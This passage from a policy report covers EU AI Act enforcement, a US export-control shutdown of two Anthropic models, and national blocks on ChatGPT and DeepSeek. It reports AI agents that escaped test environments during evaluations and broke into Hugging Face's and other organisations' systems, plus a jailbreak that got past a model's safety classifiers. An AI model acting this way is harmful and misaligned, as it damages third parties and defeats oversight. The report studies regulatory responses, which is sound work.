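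The Commission can fine a provider for a misleading answer that was merely negligent, so it does not have to show that anyone meant to deceive it. This is useful because foreign companies sometimes give European regulators wrong information, as TikTok did in Ireland. The rule covers only information that a provider supplies in response to an Article 91 request. The Commission could fine a provider for a false claim in a blog post or a safety report only if the claim broke some other duty, such as the duty to keep accurate documentation. Documents that a company volunteers also seem to fall outside the rule, so the Commission has a reason to send a formal request even to a company that is already cooperating.

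The Commission has five years after the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began. Each was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, and the Commission can fine it only for a false answer. The wording of Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, so a provider that ignores even a simple request risks a fine.

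Mätzler, a partner at Prighter, a firm that represents foreign providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler found the AI Office very cooperative before August, but says it now expects providers to have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or found another way to comply.

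According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said publicly on 9 October that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She said they covered external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

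That question had become urgent over the summer. During a July test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software vulnerabilities, agents used an unknown flaw in internal software to reach the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. A misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet, and they got in through weak passwords and unprotected services. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes the misconfiguration to Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular.

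Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing a report by Euronews, writes that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. More questions followed, though press accounts differ on when. The sequence below fits most of those accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | First "simple" requests go to providers of general-purpose models |
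| 9 and 14 October | Virkkunen describes the requests in speeches; Euronews names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients |
| 6 November | Specific questions about the incidents go to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 24 November | The Commission receives their replies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings |

The date of 6 November comes from Virkkunen, who told journalists in Lisbon at the start of the following week that specific questions about the incidents had gone out "last Friday", according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* instead cites unnamed people who say that the Commission contacted the companies about the incidents in October. KultureGeek reports two requests to each company, which fits formal letters in August and November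 but not a third in October. Bloomberg's sources may have been thinking of an informal contact, or of the month in which the first requests became news. Virkkunen's date is safer, since she named the day and was speaking three days later. She also said that the companies had already answered the first request, so the replies of 24 November must belong to the second.

In the November letters the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected the EU, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It was still asking these basic questions nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

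Virkkunen said the Commission still had to ask the companies because, although they had been reporting incidents to the AI Office as Article 55 requires, the office lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The EU thus had the reporting duty that Australia lacked but still relied partly on the press, since a regulator that receives reports one at a time cannot easily see which are missing.

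According to Bloomberg, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, though the decision could slip to January. Its spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, or any restriction or fine under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Opening proceedings would not by itself result in any of these measures. It is the formal step towards a possible fine, and the Commission can request information or access without it.

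### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The summer's incidents happened during tests, which would complicate the formal proceedings. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they are placed on the market. Another paragraph exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, also excludes models in research, development or prototyping before their release. On this basis, lawyers told Euronews that the incidents fell outside the Act.

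According to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official gave Euronews a different reading, arguing that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. This is the effects ground for jurisdiction, and it makes good sense as policy, since a break-in affects a Hugging Face customer in Berlin whether or not the model was on sale. But the text is a problem for this reading, because the Act's test for models is whether somebody placed them on the market, and Article 2 has no separate rule for models that escape.

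The official's best support in Article 2 is that its exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate, temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. An agent loose on the live internet is certainly in real-world conditions, but OpenAI meant its test to stay inside the laboratory. The Commission would therefore have to persuade a court that a failed simulation counts as testing in real-world conditions.

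Another argument rests on Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. KultureGeek mentions this duty, and Bloomberg's sources seem to have it in mind when they say that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The lawyers can reply that an unreleased model is not yet a "general-purpose AI model" under the definition, so the duty does not apply. As a compromise, the duty could take effect when the company releases the model in Europe, and the provider would then have to show that it had managed the risks during development. The Commission could then examine the July tests of any model that later went on sale, but a developer that never released the model would have no such duty.

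The lawyers' objection does not apply if a model was already on the market when it was tested, because the exemption covers only what happens before release. Companies keep testing models after release, so this could easily be true of some models in the summer's incidents. The Commission's question about which models were involved may therefore matter more than any of the others.

The Act may also cover models used only inside a company. The Commission's 2024 guidance uses Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, to determine when a model that a provider builds into its own system counts as placed on the market. Models used for purely internal processes are excepted unless they pose systemic risk. A company that uses a model with systemic risk in its European offices may therefore have placed it on the market without selling it. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create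 duties, and the argument would be weaker if only staff in California had used the model.

Timing also makes enforcement harder. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. The duties already applied in July, but a company would argue that the Commission cannot punish it for conduct that carried no fine at the time. The Commission could more easily pursue a failure that continued into August, or a misleading answer to the letters of August or November.

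The lawyers' reading of the Act is better on unreleased models. The EU's legislators deliberately chose the exemption to protect research, although the official's reading would close an obvious gap. If the Commission wants to win its first case, it would do better to rely on models that were on sale, incidents that companies should have reported, and the companies' replies. It could ask the legislators to amend the Act to cover the rest. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has not ruled on any of these questions.

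### What limits the Commission

The AI Office has little means of independently checking the answers it receives. According to an open letter from the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, summarised by Uuk, the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its requests for information with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. The AI Office has made a start by appointing a lead scientific adviser to support testing. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could be its best source on what happens inside a laboratory.

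The Commission can also hire outside experts, but most people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that build them. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider any contracts an expert has had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider may object to the Commission's choice. The duty to consult the AI Board might also slow an evaluation. The Board met on 18 November and does not expect to meet again until early March, though the Commission could presumably consult it in writing.

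Recital 169 confirms that the Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, and Article 101 allows the Court to cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, and give access to the file. These protections are reasonable, but any litigation that follows can take much longer than the procedure. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion over its shopping service in June 2017, and the Court of Justice did not settle the case until September 2024. An AI model rarely stays on sale for two years. A fine that becomes final after seven years may still deter companies, but only restricting the model could protect people from it, and a lawsuit does not automatically suspend a restriction.

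A developer can also stay out of Europe. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how firms might comply with the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose, for example by distancing their models from the EU market or by using the exemptions for research and open source. The paper notes that little of this had been documented and that its cases are mostly hypotheses drawn from other fields. It cites estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems. That would hardly drive a large developer from a market of this size, but a demand for weights or a long dispute about an unreleased model might. In 2024, Meta said it would withhold a version of its Llama model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

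If a company withholds a model from Europe, Europeans lose the product and the Commission loses its power over the company with respect to that model. The model's agents could still attack a server in Frankfurt. Withholding therefore weakens the Act most in cases like those of last summer, where the danger came from laboratories rather than products. The threat to leave is less credible from a company with a large European business, since it would have to give up its existing customers there to escape the Act entirely.

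American trade pressure affects the Commission's willingness to act more than its legal power to act. President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the investigations to add to the tension. The Commission has reason to take this seriously. In December 2025 it fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under another law, the Digital Services Act. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country.

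Nobody has shown that such pressure has delayed a decision under the AI Act. The Commission sent its first requests for information within weeks, but that is the step least likely to provoke Washington. Ordering OpenAI to hand over its weights, or fining it hundreds of millions of euros for an accident in an American laboratory, would be more likely to do so, especially if based on a disputed reading of the Act.

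The politics may be moving in the Commission's favour. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, and that the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement. Virkkunen noted in Lisbon that several American states were investigating the incidents. American prosecutors' inquiries into the same companies make it harder for Washington to call a European investigation an attack on American industry.

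## The American order that switched off two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026, the United States government made Anthropic, a developer in San Francisco, shut down two models for every user in the world in a single evening. It had no AI law to rely on, so it used export controls. The European Commission gained the power to ask for a model's withdrawal two months later and has not yet used it.

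The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to defend their own systems.

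### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

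On the afternoon of 12 June the administration called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The written order came hours after the call, according to the Miami Herald, though some accounts attach the deadline to the order. Anthropic argued that people could get the same results from other models, but did not persuade the officials. One of them later told Politico that the administration had begged the company for hours and that export controls were a last resort, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

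Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reproduces this wording from a Bloomberg report. Lutnick also warned of civil and criminal penalties. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

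The order applied only to people who were neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. It barred them from using either model, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer, including those who used them through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Its other models stayed available.

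Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Over the next two weeks the company trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because it had few users and the government could approve them by name.

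The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, but Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to readmit other partners, including those abroad. The government therefore seems to have kept a say over who could use Mythos 5 after the export controls ended.

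### What the jailbreak could do

Anthropic says that the jailbreak did not expose any capability unique to its newest models. It gave the task in Amazon's report to eight other models, and all of them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

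David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, defended the order, saying that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model (summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). The government has not published that evaluation.

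Officials may have had other worries. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 approved Mythos users. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, so some observers suspected the order was a punishment.

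If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown did not hinder attackers, because they could have used another model. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) proposes that before restricting an American model, the government should show that people cannot already get the same capability from open-weight or foreign systems. Otherwise a restriction may push users towards models that no American authority can patch, monitor or switch off. This rule makes sense for a narrow jailbreak like this one. It would make less sense if a model were somewhat better than its rivals at many kinds of attack, because the government would have to prove a difference of degree quickly.

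### How export law came to cover a chatbot's answers

American law requires companies to obtain a licence before sending certain goods, software and technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on it immediately and without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

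Export controls on AI had mostly concerned chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule extending them to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft article that has not been peer reviewed, reports that the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. Until June 2026 the government had never used export controls to stop people from using a running model.

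A person who queries Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model's weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power.

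One of the Commerce Department's two possible replies is that the answers are controlled technology, since the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which could include tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. But Lutnick's letter concerned the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

The other reply is that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws a close parallel with ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. It would be odd to treat a chat as a release of technology because someone might, with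 great effort, learn from many chats how to build a similar model.

The legal grounds Lutnick cited also fit the order poorly. One was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in particular countries. Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models might reach such users in China and Russia, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown accepts that the fear had a factual basis but knows of no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. The other ground was a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

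Lawyers disagree about the strength of the order's legal basis. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The government's case looks strong for foreign employees who handle the weights, but weak for customers who only send questions. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic did not sue. A company facing criminal penalties will usually obey an order before challenging it, and the controls ended a week after Legion sued. An order that would fail in court can therefore still keep a model offline for weeks.

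### No published standard

The Commerce Department did not publish its letter, which became public when Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence to the company only orally. Foreign customers had no hearing or appeal.

Two days later, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked what evidence he had used, whether he had judged all models by the same standard, what would persuade him to restore access and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the statute it cited. Kessler told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not need one.

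CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, notes that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Those reviews did not protect Anthropic from the order. Without a published standard, a developer cannot know which flaws will get a model switched off or which repairs will get it restored, and a foreign hospital or bank that uses the model knows even less.

Anthropic wrote on the evening of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set by Congress. War on the Rocks published a proposal for an agency to do this, with emergency powers, safeguards against capture by industry and mutual recognition with allies. But Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

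### What Washington gained

The order shows that a home state can halt a hosted model everywhere within hours. Anthropic keeps the weights on servers it controls, and its managers live where American prosecutors can charge them, so Washington did not need to block a website or ask an app store for help. It could not have done the same with an open-weight model. The Center for Data Innovation says models outside American jurisdiction are much harder to restrict and that doing so may require sanctions. The United States therefore has much the same problem with a Chinese model as Australia has with an American one.

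The shutdown also cut off American users, which the government may not have intended. This probably helped to end it, because a long outage would have angered American businesses and damaged confidence in the country's AI industry. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' analyses. If the company can identify its foreign users, a future order could cut off only them, with far less harm to American interests.

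The order gave the government no right to examine the models. American officials had tested Fable 5 before its release because Anthropic let them, and the company says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested its old and new safeguards. But the power to halt a model proved an effective way to get access. On 30 June Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff, and computing power for testing.

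Other developers can draw the same lesson. Under an executive order of 2 June, they may choose to give the government a model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company take part, Kessler answered that companies now know the government has "tools" at its disposal to limit the spread of their models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI said the government had requested this limit, which would last a short time.

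No other state gained comparable power. The UK's AI Security Institute had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. If it had found the jailbreak, it could have told Anthropic or the US government, but it could not have ordered a shutdown. No foreign government could have kept the models running for its own hospitals or banks after 12 June, or opened a formal procedure to bring them back.

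### Reactions abroad

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned publicly that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Five days after the order, he hosted the G7 summit at Évian, where Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sat beside him and urged leaders not to split over AI regulation. In Seoul, another Anthropic executive told reporters that the models would be back within days, but they were not.

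Some Europeans saw the order as a threat aimed at them. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally, whether or not the security concern was justified. The events support this, since the order also disrupted American customers and followed a complaint from an American company. But a ministry that depends on such a model loses the service whatever Washington's motive, and being a US ally would not have helped, because the first letter did not exempt allies.

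The practical damage was small this time. Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, notes that few institutions abroad had built anything important on the two models, because Fable 5 was only days old and few organisations had Mythos 5. She worries about the vulnerability the order revealed in African countries, which already rely on American, European and Chinese companies for telecommunications, cloud computing and digital identity systems. Most of the world depends on American AI, but African states also have little capital, research capacity or computing infrastructure to fall back on or bargain with. Their governments learned of the shutdown from the news.

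Abdillahi weighs four responses. Requiring developers to host their models locally would not stop an American order, because export law applies to the company and its technology wherever the servers are. Buying from Chinese firms would replace one foreign dependence with another. Shared African computing infrastructure could take five to ten years to build. She therefore most favors negotiating as a bloc, through the African Union or the continent's free trade area, for a say in decisions about restoring access.

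Negotiation is the only one of the four that could begin now, but its success depends on what African governments can offer. The EU had a rich market when the United States loosened its controls on encryption in the 1990s. By Abdillahi's own account, African states have much less to bargain with, and they were not party to those talks. A modest request may do better, such as a notice period for hospitals and other essential services before a model goes offline.

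### The price of a national model

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, examine the more ambitious option of a state building its own frontier model. Their best argument for it is a comparison with satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal deliberately and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China each developed their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, and Europe did so despite its alliance with the United States.

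AI is a worse candidate for this kind of duplication. Satellites remain useful for many years, but a model falls behind quickly, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of developing a top model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Even at the lower rate, a leading model would cost 32 times as much to develop at the end of a five-year national programme as at its start. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models.

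For these reasons Woodward and Rogoyski think that only a handful of states could train models as fast as the leaders. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access, run existing models on their own machines, pool resources with neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. They also want countries to keep spending on ordinary computer security. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, so a state that loses access to a frontier model for three weeks is not defenceless.

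Open-weight models are a better fallback than they were. In July the British and American testing bodies assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish its weights. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them than these figures suggest. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running it takes expensive hardware, which a government has to buy before an emergency.

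China could restrict access to its future open models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that it has its own export controls and might tighten them if, for instance, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. They present this as a possibility and cite no decision by Beijing. Tighter controls would not affect weights already downloaded, so a government that wants a fallback should store the best open models now and make sure it has the machines and staff to run them.

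## National blocks on foreign chatbots: DeepSeek and Grok

Only Washington could have switched off Fable 5 worldwide, but many governments can make a foreign chatbot hard to reach inside their own borders. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, set the best-known precedent on 30 March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order came four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which also binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

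### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The Garante acted after press reports of a data breach on 20 March, according to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court that later heard the case. The breach had made some users' messages and payment details visible to other people. The Garante did not tell anyone to block a website, but OpenAI turned Italian users away itself because a chatbot has to process what people type and the company had no other way to comply.

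OpenAI's managers met the regulator by video on 5 April and then asked it to lift the order. The board replied with nine demands, listed in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend the ban once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used personal data to train its models, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT. It had to let people object to this use and correct or erase false information about themselves. To train on users' chats, it had to rely on their consent or its own "legitimate interest" instead of its contract with them. It also had to ask Italian users their age. The last two demands, a plan for verifying users' ages and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

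ChatGPT came back to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) explains that OpenAI had chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis, which let it keep training on users' chats unless they opted out. Users with an Italian internet address saw a box asking them to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's permission, according to The Next Web (2023). People throughout Europe could use the form for objecting to training, so one country's order changed the service in many others.

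The Garante won better information and some new rights for users. It did not inspect the model, and OpenAI did not have to retrain or delete anything. The age check accepted whatever date a child typed in. Still, both the company and the public knew what OpenAI had to do to reopen and by when. Anthropic's customers had no such list of conditions in June 2026.

### What became of the fine

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without first establishing a legal basis, had told users too little, had no proper age checks and had never carried out the campaign demanded in 2023. It also found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 data breach. This last finding came closest to punishing a company for what it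 tells a regulator, though it concerned a failure to report rather than a false statement.

OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. It accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante was the wrong authority.

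Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with the authority of that country. OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian ban. The Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Garante then sent Ireland the breaches it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished. The court held that the Garante should have sent them all, because it had not yet taken a final decision. The judge relied on a non-binding 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body of national privacy authorities.

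Legal commentators disagree on whether Ireland can now punish the same conduct. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, presumes that the Irish authority will take over the case. *Establish, Then Escape?*, published on *European Law Blog*, argues that Ireland's authority comes from the company's establishment there and so cannot cover breaches that ended before the establishment existed, which would leave nobody able to punish them. The Board's opinion was meant to prevent this kind of gap, which gives an Irish regulator a reason to try. But only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, and a company in OpenAI's position would certainly raise it.

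The Garante stopped the service within days, but three years later it had collected none of the fine. The judgment also left the power to halt a service more intact than the power to fine. ADVANT Nctm notes that a national authority can still take urgent measures under Article 66 of the GDPR even when another country's authority is in charge, though these last at most three months.

### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

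DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a chatbot in January 2025 that quickly became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. The Garante sent it questions on 28 January. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the website still worked and existing users could log in.

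The same day, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The board found that the company "unquestionably" served Italians, stored their data in China, had not properly answered its questions and had appointed no representative in the EU. The order came two days after the first letter. But it was addressed only to two companies in China that had just denied the Garante's authority, and it gave Italian network operators no instructions. The only visible restriction was the missing app, which DeepSeek had withdrawn itself before the order.

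DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea, where it had admitted that it had not taken some of the country's privacy rules into account. Its apps disappeared from the Korean versions of both app stores on the evening of Saturday 15 February 2025, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). That report describes this as a pause by DeepSeek, while others say the Personal Information Protection Commission suspended the downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, though the commission's vice chairman urged them not to enter personal information, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*.

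During the pause the commission inspected how DeepSeek handled data. It found that the company had sent Korean users' information to firms in China and the United States without consent, including the text of their prompts, which went to Volcano, a cloud platform owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had done so to improve the user experience and had blocked the transfer of prompts since 10 April, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules* reports. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days. By then DeepSeek had published a privacy policy in Korean and let users opt out of transfers of their information to China and the United States, though it accepted only some of the commission's recommendations.

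In March, the commission's chairman, Ko Hak-su, attributed this cooperation to the fact that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important and had promised to try to comply (reported in Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025)). DeepSeek had said the opposite about the Italian market. The commission also saw more than either European regulator because it traced where the data went. Tracing data is easier than examining a model, because an investigator who controls a phone can watch what an app sends. This method does not show what Volcano did with the prompts it had already received.

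On 6 May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to either withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did not comply, so on 27 June Kamp reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, 2025). GDPR violations normally lead to fines, so heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* called a block on this basis a novelty.

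Apple and Google refused to block DeepSeek, so more than six months of correspondence had not led to the app's removal. According to *Apple und Google verweigern DeepSeek-Sperre*, a German report from 2026, the commissioner's next step was to use the complaints procedure that the DSA requires platforms to have, and then to go to an independent dispute body, which cannot impose a binding decision.

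| Case | What the authority did | What stopped | What kept working | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | Ordered OpenAI to stop processing data from Italy | The service in Italy | Access through another country | Back after 29 days, with changes |
| Italy, DeepSeek, 2025 | Gave DeepSeek the same kind of order | New downloads, before the order | Website and existing accounts, on the day of the order | DeepSeek denied that EU law applied |
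| South Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | Had new downloads suspended and inspected data flows | New downloads | Apps already installed | Back after 72 days, with changes |
| Berlin, DeepSeek, 2025–26 | Reported the app to Apple and Google | Nothing | Everything | Both stores refused |

The German report asks why Apple, which has often removed apps at the request of the Chinese authorities, would not do so for a German one. The most likely reason is legal. Anyone can send the kind of notice Berlin sent, and the store must then review it and reach its own decision. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this makes Apple and Google judge complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could become "illegal" in one country and stay available in the next. The objection is a good one, because to agree with Berlin, Apple would have had to decide whether Chinese law protects Germans'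 data adequately, with no court ruling to rely on. A binding order would have spared Apple that decision, but the DSA does not itself give a privacy authority the power to issue one.

In 2026 about a dozen European authorities were still investigating DeepSeek separately, because it has no establishment in the EU and so no lead authority. *Establish, Then Escape?* points out that, under the Rome judgment, if DeepSeek opened an office in one member state and had it recognised shortly before a fine, that fine and every other pending one would fall. DeepSeek has little reason to do this while it can ignore the authorities from Hangzhou. The tactic would be more useful to a company that wants to stay in Europe and faces possible fines for past conduct.

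### Grok and the images of January 2026

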